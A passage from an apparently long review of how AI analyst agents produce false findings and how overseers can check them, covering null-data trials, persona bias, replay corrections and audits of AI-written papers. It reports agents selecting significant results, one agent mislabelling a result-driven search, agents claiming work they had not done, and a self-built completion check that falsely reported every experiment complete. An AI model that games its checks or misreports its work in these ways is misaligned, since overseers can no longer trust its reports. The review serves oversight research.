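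Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for why agents overfit so little. An agent that chooses each experiment in response to earlier scores could follow an enormous number of paths, and correcting for all of them would rule out almost any finding. But if a short text is enough to describe the final strategy, the number of possible short texts limits how closely the strategy can fit the examples. With descriptions of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of V, and n independent scoring examples, the gap between measured and true error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

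√{[(B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)] / 2n}

This bound is loose. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 50,000 examples, it allows a gap of about 6 percentage points. With only 5,000 examples, it allows about 20. The experiments are more convincing. One agent searched for a good training strategy on each of eight datasets, another summarized the strategy in 32 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data alone. The third agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

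The searching agent did just as well when it learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, this restriction limits the gap to 4.7 points.

Bertran and colleagues then encouraged agents to overfit by giving them the scoring examples and telling them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents scored more than 10% better on those examples than on new data. Summaries of 128 tokens reproduced none of those 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. An overseer could use the same test on an agent's reported improvement.

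These results are consistent with the large overstatements Hu and Tang reported, because Bertran and colleagues' scoring sets had at least 5,000 examples, while those in Hu and Tang's worst cases had 16. With 16 examples, the bound allows a gap of 34 points even for a single strategy fixed in advance, and short instructions can't protect an agent from that much noise.

The bound also assumes independent examples, which an agent's own record rarely provides. Bob's claim that it works better on Thursdays takes only a few tokens to state, but the sessions it was based on included too few Thursdays to support it.

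## How often AI analysts report effects that are not there

Measuring how often an AI analyst reports a false effect requires data whose true effects are known. Bob's posts don't meet this requirement, because nobody knows which of Bob's lessons helped. The simplest suitable data contains no effects at all. In 2026 several research groups gave agents such data, or gave many agents the same data to see how much their answers differed.

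### Findings in data without effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 randomized trials of an imaginary employment-support program. Each trial had 2,000 participants, with half of those at each site randomly assigned to the program. The program had no effect on any of the nine outcomes measured, such as earnings, debt and health, after either 6 or 12 months.

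An agent had to report "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, explain its choice, and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A codebook fixed the regression method, but the agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables.

A single test fixed in advance would be significant in about 5 of 100 such trials. The table gives results for two OpenAI and two Anthropic models. Its last three columns cover only the reports that led with a significant finding.

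| Model | Led with p ≤ 0.05 | Tests the agent counted (median) | Applied its own correction | Gave corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The tests were sound, and the false findings came from choosing which test to report. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran programs that Luna had written for this task on fresh data with no effects, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about as many as expected by chance.

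The nine outcomes and two dates allow 18 basic tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in about 60% of trials, and overlap between outcomes would lower that figure. To reach 98%, Luna must often have also tested subgroups of participants or changed the control variables.

The result also held on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and consumer choices, and either reassigned the treatment at random or invented one, so there was no effect to find. Luna's headline result was statistically significant in 99 of 102 datasets.

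These rates apply to open-ended requests for one finding in data with many outcomes, not to AI analysts in general. An agent told to run one particular test would have only one result to report. But an agent that searches its own record for ways to improve has much the same task as the agents in these trials.

### Wording, personas and refusals

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a small enough p-value. A model may refuse a blunt request to do this. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues at Stanford, February 2026) tested how coding agents respond. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), which summarizes that study and a similar one, standard instructions or instructions that favoured one direction shifted the agents' estimates only modestly. More explicit prompting could get around the agents' safeguards, and they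 then inflated their estimates.

A model that refuses on one task won't necessarily be cautious on the next. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the "most statistically compelling finding" about a minimum-wage increase. The model declined to lead with that finding in 97% of runs, and how often it chose its main analysis did not depend on the p-value. But it led with a false finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials, where the request was milder.

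Miao and colleagues tested whether a stated belief alone would change an agent's results. They wrote two opposing personas for each of four disputed questions, on immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria. Each persona was a short paragraph stating a belief, followed by the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 as its result. The study ran 20 agents per persona, producing 160 reports.

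On the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had analyzed the same surveys. For each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share, the estimates of anti- and pro-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of support on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding.

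Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relation. The gap shrank to 0.8 points but did not disappear, so agents with opposite beliefs were finding opposite effects in noise.

The personas made almost no difference in the first round. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose a result to report. In one case, two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent accepted it, while the pro-immigration agent suspected confounding between countries and planned more controls. Bob made a similar choice when its program checked for confounders only in the lessons that seemed harmful.

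A different AI model judged that 137 of the 160 reports (86%) had no major methodological error. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the reports, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them (78%). The AI and human reviewers all saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 alternatives, so they could not detect selection.

The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. This is weak support for the AI reviewer, though Miao and colleagues call it moderate agreement. If the reviewer passed 86% of those 40 reports, as it did overall, it would have agreed with the majority about 70% of the time by chance.

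Personas may no longer affect newer models' findings. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment after correcting errors in the data file. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant effect that matched their persona. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. However, GPT-6-Luna also led with a false finding in 97 of 99 simulated trials, so its resistance to personas did not prevent it from selecting significant results.

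Agents can also reach opposite answers without being assigned personas. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found it had grown about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found it had fallen almost 5% a year. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price roughly doubled.

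Written criticism from other AI agents did not bring the estimates closer together. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the same five highly rated reports, which used different measures of volume, and 136 of the 150 agents switched measures. Many switched from dollar volume to share volume or the reverse. The agents converged on other questions, but they had all read the same reports, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

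### The m-value and the agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues proposed a way to give reviewers the missing alternatives. Their agentic bootstrap uses AI agents to produce many defensible analyses of the same data:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyze the data, and the software logs every model they fit.
3. Reviewer agents repair errors where they can and discard analyses with major faults.
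4. The remaining analyses form a reference distribution for the reported result.

The m-value measures how unusual a reported result is within that distribution. For a reported statistic t, such as an estimate divided by its standard error, it is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below t) and (share at or above t)

Gunsilius and colleagues collected 811 analyses of the immigration data from 60 agents. One agent reported a result 2.63 standard errors below zero. About 12% of the analyses had results at least that far below zero, so the m-value was 0.23 and the result was not unusual.

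Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to build a reference distribution of 4,392 analyses for this question. They used it to judge 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams had reported typical analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

The m-value depends on the personas, because adding agents with extreme views widens the distribution and makes an extreme result look more ordinary. A small m-value is a reason to ask why someone chose that analysis, but it doesn't prove that the result is false.

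A large m-value is even less informative when the data are an agent's operating record. If the agent's memory file grew and its grades rose over the same period by coincidence, almost every analysis of their levels would find a strong relation, and that finding would get a large m-value. The agentic bootstrap varies only the analysis, so it can't correct for a coincidence in the data that nearly every analysis would detect.

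### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Most of the agents in the simulated trials corrected for multiple testing somewhere in their reports. The openings of 65% of Sonnet's significant reports, 54% of Opus's and 1% of Luna's included a clear warning that the finding failed, for instance because it didn't survive a correction.

However, none of the agents returned the corrected p-value as the p-value of its finding, so a program that collects these results would receive only the uncorrected number. An agent that saves only its headline result to its notes could also lose the warning, much as Bob repeated a gain of 33% after withdrawing it.

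The corrections also relied on an unstable count of tests. In the minimum-wage experiment, Sol counted 26 analyses, and a Holm correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran Sol on parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A valid count would have to include every analysis that Sol might have reported if the data had looked different. The reruns alone produced 129 distinct analyses, and correcting for only 38 would raise 0.027 to 1.

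Sol's list of 26 was therefore too short for a valid correction, but correcting for it was still enough to dismiss the finding. Sol's corrections could also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and made no correction in the other nine, and 30 of the 49 effects remained significant. A correction based on how often Sol selected that analysis kept 39 of the 49 significant.

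### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues measure whether an agent picks an analysis more often when its p-value happens to be small, which does not require counting tests.

An agent might report a link between long instructions and low grades, with a p-value of 0.02. In 10,000 datasets where instruction length has no effect, the test would give a p-value of 0.02 or less about 200 times. If the agent would report the analysis in half of those 200 datasets but in only a tenth of the other 9,800, it would report it 100 + 980 = 1,080 times. The p-value would be 0.02 or less in 100 of those reports, so the p-value corrected for selective reporting is 100/1,080, or about 0.093.

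The selection multiplier is the chance that the agent picks the analysis when the p-value is this small, divided by its overall chance of picking it. Here it is 0.5/0.108, or about 4.6, and multiplying the p-value of 0.02 by this ratio gives 0.093 again. If the agent is equally likely to pick the analysis whatever the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change.

In general, if the agent picks the analysis in a share a of the favourable datasets and a share b of the others, a p-value of p becomes

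corrected p = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Researchers can't rerun a human colleague hundreds of times without the colleague remembering, but they can reset an agent. The replay method estimates a and b in four steps:

1. Save the program for the agent's chosen analysis, along with its p-value on the full data.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved program on each. Put those with a p-value at or below the original in one pile and the rest in another.
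3. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from both piles, with the original instructions, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Put the two shares into the formula.

Running the saved program takes very little compute compared with running the agent, so the analyst can sort thousands of subsamples before starting any replays. The subsamples must look like ordinary datasets. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain why, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the codebook as well. They also drew each row at most once, since an agent might react to duplicates.

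Luna's analysis of the immigration data is a real example. Its instructions came from a fictional researcher whose team worked with pro-immigration groups and who asked for the most compelling finding. Luna tested six measures of welfare support, found negative estimates for all of them and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, Luna described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

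The replays contradicted that description. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but in only 32 of 500 others. The correction multiplied the p-value by 2.42, raising it from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding remained significant, so the correction doesn't reject everything an agent selects.

In the minimum-wage experiment, the correction raised Luna's p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the stricter test that Gunsilius and colleagues use. Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result. An AI reviewer found 98.5% of Luna's analyses methodologically sound, so better technique had not removed this selection.

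### Corrected error rates

The next table gives Luna's false positive rates at the 5% level, before and after the replay correction. In the "after" column, a finding counts as significant only if the upper limit of its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Data with no effect | Datasets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness | 34 | 100% | 8.8% |
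| Mothers' employment | 34 | 97.1% | 0% |
| Consumer choices | 34 | 94.1% | 8.8% |

The improvement is very large, but the exact rate after correction is uncertain. The 5.1% is five false positives in 99 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

The median multiplier in the simulated trials was 19 because selection was so strong. Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. Estimating such a small share takes many replays, and the 5.1% figure required 640 replays per trial. In 19 of the 99 trials, Luna did not choose the original analysis in any replay, so the method could not give an estimate and counted the result as not significant.

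The replay test also misses real effects more often than a test fixed in advance. When Gunsilius and colleagues made the program raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the fixed test detected the effect in 79% of trials and the replay test in 49%. With a rise of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 99% and 88%. Anyone who knows beforehand which test they need will therefore do better to specify it than to let an agent search and then correct the result.

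### Replay on an agent's operating record

The replay method assumes that the rows of the data are independent draws from a single source. It can also use whole groups instead of rows, provided the groups are independent. In the immigration example, Gunsilius and colleagues drew 16 of the 46 countries at a time and kept every respondent from each. They state that their paper does not cover dependence across units, as in time series.

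When applied to an agent's telemetry, the method could correct for selection and still miss autocorrelation. In the earlier example of 720 hourly readings, the link between reply delays and errors had an ordinary p-value below one in ten million, but about 0.08 after allowing for autocorrelation. If the agent would have tested this pair of columns regardless of the data, the method multiplies the ordinary p-value by 1, leaving it unchanged. Even multiplying it by 19 would leave it below about one in 500,000.

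The multiplier corrects a p-value that was valid before the agent selected it. Here the p-value was wrong from the start.

Random subsamples also make the dependence harder for the replayed agents to detect. If an analyst draws 72 of the 720 hours at random, neighbouring rows in the subsample are about ten hours apart on average. An autocorrelation of 0.9 between consecutive hours in the full record falls to about 0.47 between neighbouring rows in the subsample. An agent that would have noticed long slow spells in the full record might miss them in the subsample and choose a different analysis.

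The subsamples also don't behave like new records. If the 720 rows were independent, a chance correlation between unrelated columns would typically be about 0.04, and the random scatter of about 0.11 added by taking a subsample of 72 rows would mostly hide it. With the autocorrelation in this example, the chance correlation in the full record is itself about 0.11, so much of it will reappear in every subsample and the replayed agents will keep finding the same accidental pattern.

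Block subsampling would instead draw stretches of consecutive days, such as three at a time. The replayed agents would see slow spells like those in the real record and could correct for them in the usual ways. But a 30-day record contains only ten separate three-day blocks, so hundreds of replays would reuse the same few days. If the agent had switched models halfway through the month, the blocks from before and after the switch would also come from different processes.

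Block subsampling would not fix the original p-value either. The agent's analysis would have to account for autocorrelation, for example with a wide Newey-West window, before the multiplier could correct for selection. Gunsilius and colleagues note that a version with blocks would need further assumptions and its own proof.

A company with many agents could treat each agent's whole record as one unit and draw random sets of agents. This fits the method better, as long as the agents don't share outages, model updates or other causes of good and bad days.

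Saved notes can also violate the method's requirement that starting instructions not depend on the data. If every replay begins with a note about a pattern the agent found earlier in the same record, most replays may test that pattern, and the multiplier will then be close to 1. To account for the earlier search, an overseer would have to restart the agent from a point before it wrote the note.

### Evidence on time series

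No study appears to have measured how often AI agents overlook autocorrelation, so the evidence so far is indirect. Researchers could measure this by adapting the simulated trials to give agents unrelated columns that drift or cluster.

Gao and Xiao provide the closest thing to a count. They recorded how their 150 agents calculated standard errors for trends in the trading data, where neighbouring days tend to be alike. About 80% used Newey-West or a similar method that allows for this autocorrelation. About one in five ignored it, with 11% allowing only for unequal variance and 9% making no adjustment.

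The agents that did allow for autocorrelation often used a short window, with a median of 10 lags and a range of 2 to 252. The old rule of thumb also gives 10 lags for the 2,516 trading days in the data, whereas the rule that Lazarus and colleagues recommend gives 65. If the residuals had a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.9, a test at the 5% level with a ten-day window would produce false positives more than 20% of the time.

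All 150 agents fitted a linear time trend to either the values or their logarithms, and none used first differences. Fitting a line this way would be risky if any of the series behaved like a random walk. Gao and Xiao did not test whether the agents' standard errors were right. They instructed the agents to report an average yearly change, which may have encouraged them to fit straight lines.

In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) tested LLM agents' basic knowledge of time series with two sets of multiple-choice questions on topics including trends, noise, anomalies and causality. The best agent, which could both read the raw numbers and run code, answered 78% of one set and 66% of the other correctly, compared with 40% and 29% for random guessing.

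Rechtorík and colleagues also used a language model to classify the agents' mistakes. One category was unjustified assumptions about the data, such as that a series is stationary. Agents that ran code often chose a suitable statistical test and then misread its result. On one set of questions, a model was worse at spotting abrupt changes when it could run code than when it worked only from the raw numbers. This weakness matters for operating records because a new model or grader can abruptly shift a series. But the experiments used two open models that are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so current agents may make these mistakes less often.

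## How overseers and research agents can check a reported finding

An overseer often receives a finding as one sentence and a p-value. Since AI analysts tend to report the most significant result they find, the overseer needs to check how the agent got that result. The order of the checks matters, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an agent reports that a new setting for retrying failed tool calls has reduced its errors. It ran 100 sessions a day, with the setting on for 10 days and off for another 10. Errors averaged 2.65 per session with the setting and 3.00 without it, with a standard deviation of 2. If the 2,000 sessions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.089. The difference of 0.35 is 3.9 standard errors from zero, so the agent reports a p-value of about 0.0001.

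### The raw record and the standard error

The overseer should start by recalculating both averages from the session records, grouping sessions by start time because grouping by end time misled Bob in its test of code maps. Bob's corrected program subtracts each session's length from its end time to find its start time, and sets aside sessions that overlap a switch. With 100 sessions a day, each lasting 25 minutes, about two would overlap each switch, too few to explain the result here.

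Rerunning the agent's code can miss errors in it. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, describes an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. About 85% were computationally reproducible, yet 26 contained substantive coding errors. Since at most 17 articles failed to reproduce, at least nine of those 26 reproduced despite their errors. In the invented example, the agent's code would give z = 3.9 every time, because the formula for the standard error is wrong. Since the audit, a World Bank team has released a code-review procedure for agents, with more than 60 checks.

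That formula ignores the fact that sessions on the same day resemble each other. If any two sessions on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is

1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8

The true standard error is about 4.6 (√20.8) times the reported one. This reduces z to 0.86 and raises the p-value to about 0.39.

The overseer can confirm this without the formula by averaging the errors for each day, then comparing the averages for the 10 days that used the setting with those for the 10 days that didn't. If sessions were independent, the daily averages in each group would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If sessions on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.91.

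The finding would pass the 5% test only if the within-day correlation were below about 0.03. At a correlation of 0.2, about two-thirds of settings with no effect would pass the ordinary test if the agent switched them by day.

The overseer should also ask why the agent chose those days. If it switched the setting on after bad days, errors would probably have fallen anyway.

### The search, the placebo dates and the holdout

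The next step is to find out what else the agent tried. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a 2025 study of AI systems that carry out research, includes an audit prompt for this purpose. The auditing model receives the final paper along with the code and logs of every attempted experiment, then checks whether the research system reported only the run with the best test score.

Suppose the log records that the agent compared six settings on five measures of error, for a total of 30 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the reported p-value of 0.0001 by 30, which gives 0.003. The finding would still look convincing, so an overseer who counted the tests but ignored the days would approve it.

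In other cases, the number of tests determines whether the finding is significant. If the within-day correlation were 0.01, z would be about 2.8 and the p-value about 0.006, which is significant for a single test but rises to 0.17 after multiplying by 30 to account for the number of tests. The overseer therefore has to correct the standard error before correcting for the search, whether by counting tests or by replaying the agent.

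An overseer can also check the finding with placebo dates, a method that doesn't depend on the estimated correlation. If the record contains 120 days from before the setting existed, the overseer can place the same 20-day pattern of "on" and "off" days at 101 positions in those days. Suppose 38 of these positions show a difference of at least 0.35 errors in either direction. With the actual period included, the placebo p-value is 39/102, or 0.38, close to the corrected value of 0.39.

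The last check on the original claim is a holdout period. Before it starts, the overseer saves the measure, the exclusion rules, the length of the period and the test in a dated file that the agent can't edit. The agent then collects new data, and the overseer runs the test once.

However, another 20 days of switching the setting by day would make a poor holdout. If the setting reduced errors by 0.2 standard deviations (0.4 errors per session), the test would detect the reduction only about 16% of the time, so it would probably not detect an effect whether or not the setting worked.

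These checks leave open whether the setting reduces errors. After the correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.2 errors per session to an increase of 0.5, so the overseer needs a better experiment to find out.

### Assigning the setting by session

In a stronger test, software randomly turns the setting on or off before each session, with equal odds. Good and bad days then affect both groups about equally, and the analyst can compare sessions within the same day.

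The number of days this saves follows from the variance formulas. A test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. (The threshold is 1.96, and another 0.84 puts 80% of results beyond it.) With D days of m sessions, half of them with the setting, the variance of the difference is

4σ²f/(mD)

where f is the factor for dependence. If the agent switches by day, f is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, or 20.8 in this example. If software randomizes by session and the analyst compares within days, f is 1 − ρ, or 0.8. For an effect of δ standard deviations, the required number of days is therefore

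D = 4 × 2.8² × f/(mδ²)

| True effect (standard deviations) | Days needed, switched by day | Days needed, randomized by session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 650 | 26 |
| 0.2 | about 160 | 7 |
| 0.4 | about 40 | 2 |

The shorter trial also exposes fewer sessions to the worse option. If the setting prevents 0.4 errors per session, leaving it off for half the trial leads to about 140 extra errors over seven days and about 3,200 over 160 days.

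### When memory carries an effect into the next session

The formula for randomizing by session assumes that the setting affects only the session in which it is on, which may not hold for an agent with memory. Suppose the setting prevents 0.2 errors in the current session and, because the agent leaves clearer notes, another 0.2 in the next one. Keeping it on permanently would prevent 0.4 errors per session. But if a coin toss decides the setting for each session, both groups are equally likely to follow a session that had it on. Both therefore benefit equally from the clearer notes, and the measured reduction is only 0.2.

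Carry-over can also create a false benefit. If the setting makes the agent postpone difficult steps, it might prevent 0.4 errors in one session and cause 0.4 in the next. The trial would show a reduction of 0.4 even though the setting doesn't reduce errors overall.

Companies have the same problem when they test a change by switching it on and off over time, which statisticians call a switchback experiment. Switching more often gives more comparisons, but the effects of one condition then carry over into more of the data from the other. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) derives the schedule with the smallest variance in the worst case. That schedule randomizes about once per carry-over period, with the first and last blocks twice as long as the others.

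If an effect lasts for five more sessions, the agent would toss the coin every five sessions. The analyst could then use only the sessions whose previous five sessions had the same setting. This keeps roughly half of the data, so detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about two weeks instead of one, which is still far less than 160 days.

If the agent keeps its notes forever, no block is long enough, so the engineer could run separate copies of the agent, each with its own memory, and assign each copy a setting. Two copies would not be enough, because one bad early note could make one copy worse for the whole trial. With several copies, the engineer can also randomize over both copies and time, as *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes. The paper adds that in small experiments, assigning equal numbers of units to each condition often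 gives a lower variance than independent coin tosses.

### Meta's experimentation agent

Meta has built some of these checks into an agent that its staff use for A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a product. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model selects the procedures and their order, while fixed code calculates every number in the tables and figures.

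For example, an employee might ask for a report every morning on how an experiment is doing. The model checks which dates have data and requests results for those dates. The tools reject dates outside the experiment. The model must also retrieve the results of data-integrity checks, such as whether the assignment worked properly. A template then blocks the report if a section is empty or any table or figure lacks a link to an approved tool's output.

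Meta first let the model write its own Python code for these requests, but this was slower and caused more errors. The company now mostly uses commands with fixed arguments. It also limited the agent's reference documents to those that experts had checked, and the agent's answers improved because the documents no longer contradicted each other.

Daley and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for the approach. The template made reports on the same request more alike, which shows consistency rather than accuracy. The more useful evidence comes from a question-and-answer forum to which Meta connected the agent. No template applied there, and another model judged the agent's answers correct noticeably less often. Forum questions may also have been harder, so the missing template may not explain the whole drop.

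Fixed code did not stop people from searching for a significant result. In some sessions the agent itself suggested removing days with unfavourable readings. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" A 28-day experiment contains 22 7-day periods. Testing just four that don't overlap would give at least one false positive about 19% of the time, and searching all 22 raises the chance further.

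Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or dates, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after seeing the results. Staff may look anywhere when debugging, but should base a launch decision on the measures, success criteria and duration they chose beforehand. Daley and colleagues do not report how often these searches occur or how many the audit catches.

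### Inspecting the files behind 135 AI-written papers

Meta's auditors can see the whole session, but many readers of AI research see only the final report. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) compared AI-written papers with the files behind them to learn how much those readers can miss. The group, centred on Carnegie Mellon University, asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers.

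The agents' instructions listed the requirements for a valid submission, including that every number in the paper must match an entry in the logs. Another AI agent, running GPT-6 Astra, then checked each paper against its code and logs and found integrity failures in 114 of the 135 papers. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent that wrote the paper claimed work it had not completed.

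Some of the failures would undermine the audit of the invented claim. In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records, such as training logs for each random seed or the required dated plan written before the evaluation. Without those records, an overseer can't count the attempts or confirm that a hypothesis came before the results.

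The agents had also checked their own work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had judged its own work too leniently in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two problem sizes but left four of them out of the launch program. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete.

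The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule under which a paper failed if it missed even one of its roughly 18 integrity criteria. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of criteria at random, it would reject about 30% of perfect papers. But strictness can't explain most of the failures. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, 31 papers passed instead of 21, and six of the nine agents still had no passing papers.

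The judge, GPT-6 Astra, may also have been biased, because it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again. It passed twice as many but ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first. The ranking therefore has some independent support, but the pass rate depends partly on the judge.

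### Where the wrong numbers come from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run, so invention was not the main cause. Simply searching the files for each number missed 87% to 95% of these errors.

They wrote a program that looks for the right source as well as the right value:

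1. Find every result in the files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. Compare the words around the number with the labels on each result, and keep the best match.
3. Repeat the search with up to ten nearby false values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. Certify the number only if its best match is close enough and beats the best match for every false value.

Like placebo dates, the false values show how good a match would arise by chance alone. In one paper, an accuracy of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

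People who checked the program's work agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, or 92%, but it certified only about a quarter of all numerical claims. People could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other, so an overseer who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more than half the time.

### A society of 936 research agents

A larger experiment, *A Society of AI Scientists* (19 November 2026), compared reviewers that read only the text with reviewers that ran the code. Over 12 weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. These figures come from *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026).

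The journal's text-only referees noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these mentioned the limitation, so their objections barely distinguished faulty drafts from corrected ones.

When the referees ran out of computing credit, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

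In a more systematic test, a guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into programs and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones. Reading the text therefore gave only a rough indication of which problems mattered.

Agents that recalculated main findings from saved files reproduced every claim they tested, whereas Lee and colleagues found many contradictory numbers. One likely reason for the difference is that the society kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files. The tasks and the choice of claims also differed, so the ledger may not be the only reason.

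A conclusion can be wrong even when its numbers are correct. According to Maier, 68% of 552 abstracts with null results presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Agents have also plotted thousands of errors caused by usage limits as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An agent studying its own telemetry could misinterpret correct numbers in the same way, and linking each number to the file it came from would not prevent this.

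Other evidence is more favorable to reviewers that only read the paper. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is a good reason to use AI reviewers, but a reviewer who never opens the program is unlikely to notice that it overwrites failed attempts, because the resulting paper can still be sensible.

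Inspecting the files can add little running time. Lee and colleagues spent about 1,943 hours producing the papers and 63 hours grading them, so the inspection added about 3%.

### Better agents, fixed procedures or new experiments

One response to these failures is to wait for better agents, since progress has been fast. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many known types of error AI systems detect in policy research. The best models found about 30% in early 2025, and by July 2026 one found 99% in tests with a single error. In *Into the Unknown*, none of Claude Opus 5's papers passed the integrity check, compared with four of Opus 5.5's, and OpenAI's models improved from six passes to 11. In the society's first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication without being prompted.

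These results make AI reviewers much more useful, but an agent can more easily find an error when asked than doubt a result it has just produced. A reviewer built on the same model as the author may also share its blind spots. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) therefore has a model from another family rerun each study from its records. The paper also reports all five runs of its final system, four of them pre-registered, so readers know that nobody selected the best. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that draws reviewers from different model families where possible and publishes a log of every submission, review and decision.

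Supporters of fixed procedures, such as those in Meta's system, don't want to rely on the agent's judgment at all, but a fixed procedure repeats any mistake its designers made. If its code treated sessions as independent, it would produce z = 3.9 for the invented claim every time, with a complete link to the source. Narrow tools also rule out some useful analyses. Meta's agent once found in ten minutes that a measure was counting some data twice, which would otherwise have taken a day. None of its written procedures covered the problem, so the agent had to write its own queries.

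Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that neither better analysis nor stricter procedures can replace new experiments. A programmer can run a program to see whether it fails, but a data analyst can always try another model or exclude another group, which produces more explanations without ruling any out. Only an experiment designed to distinguish between the explanations can rule some out. Until someone runs one, Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's conclusion as a hypothesis.

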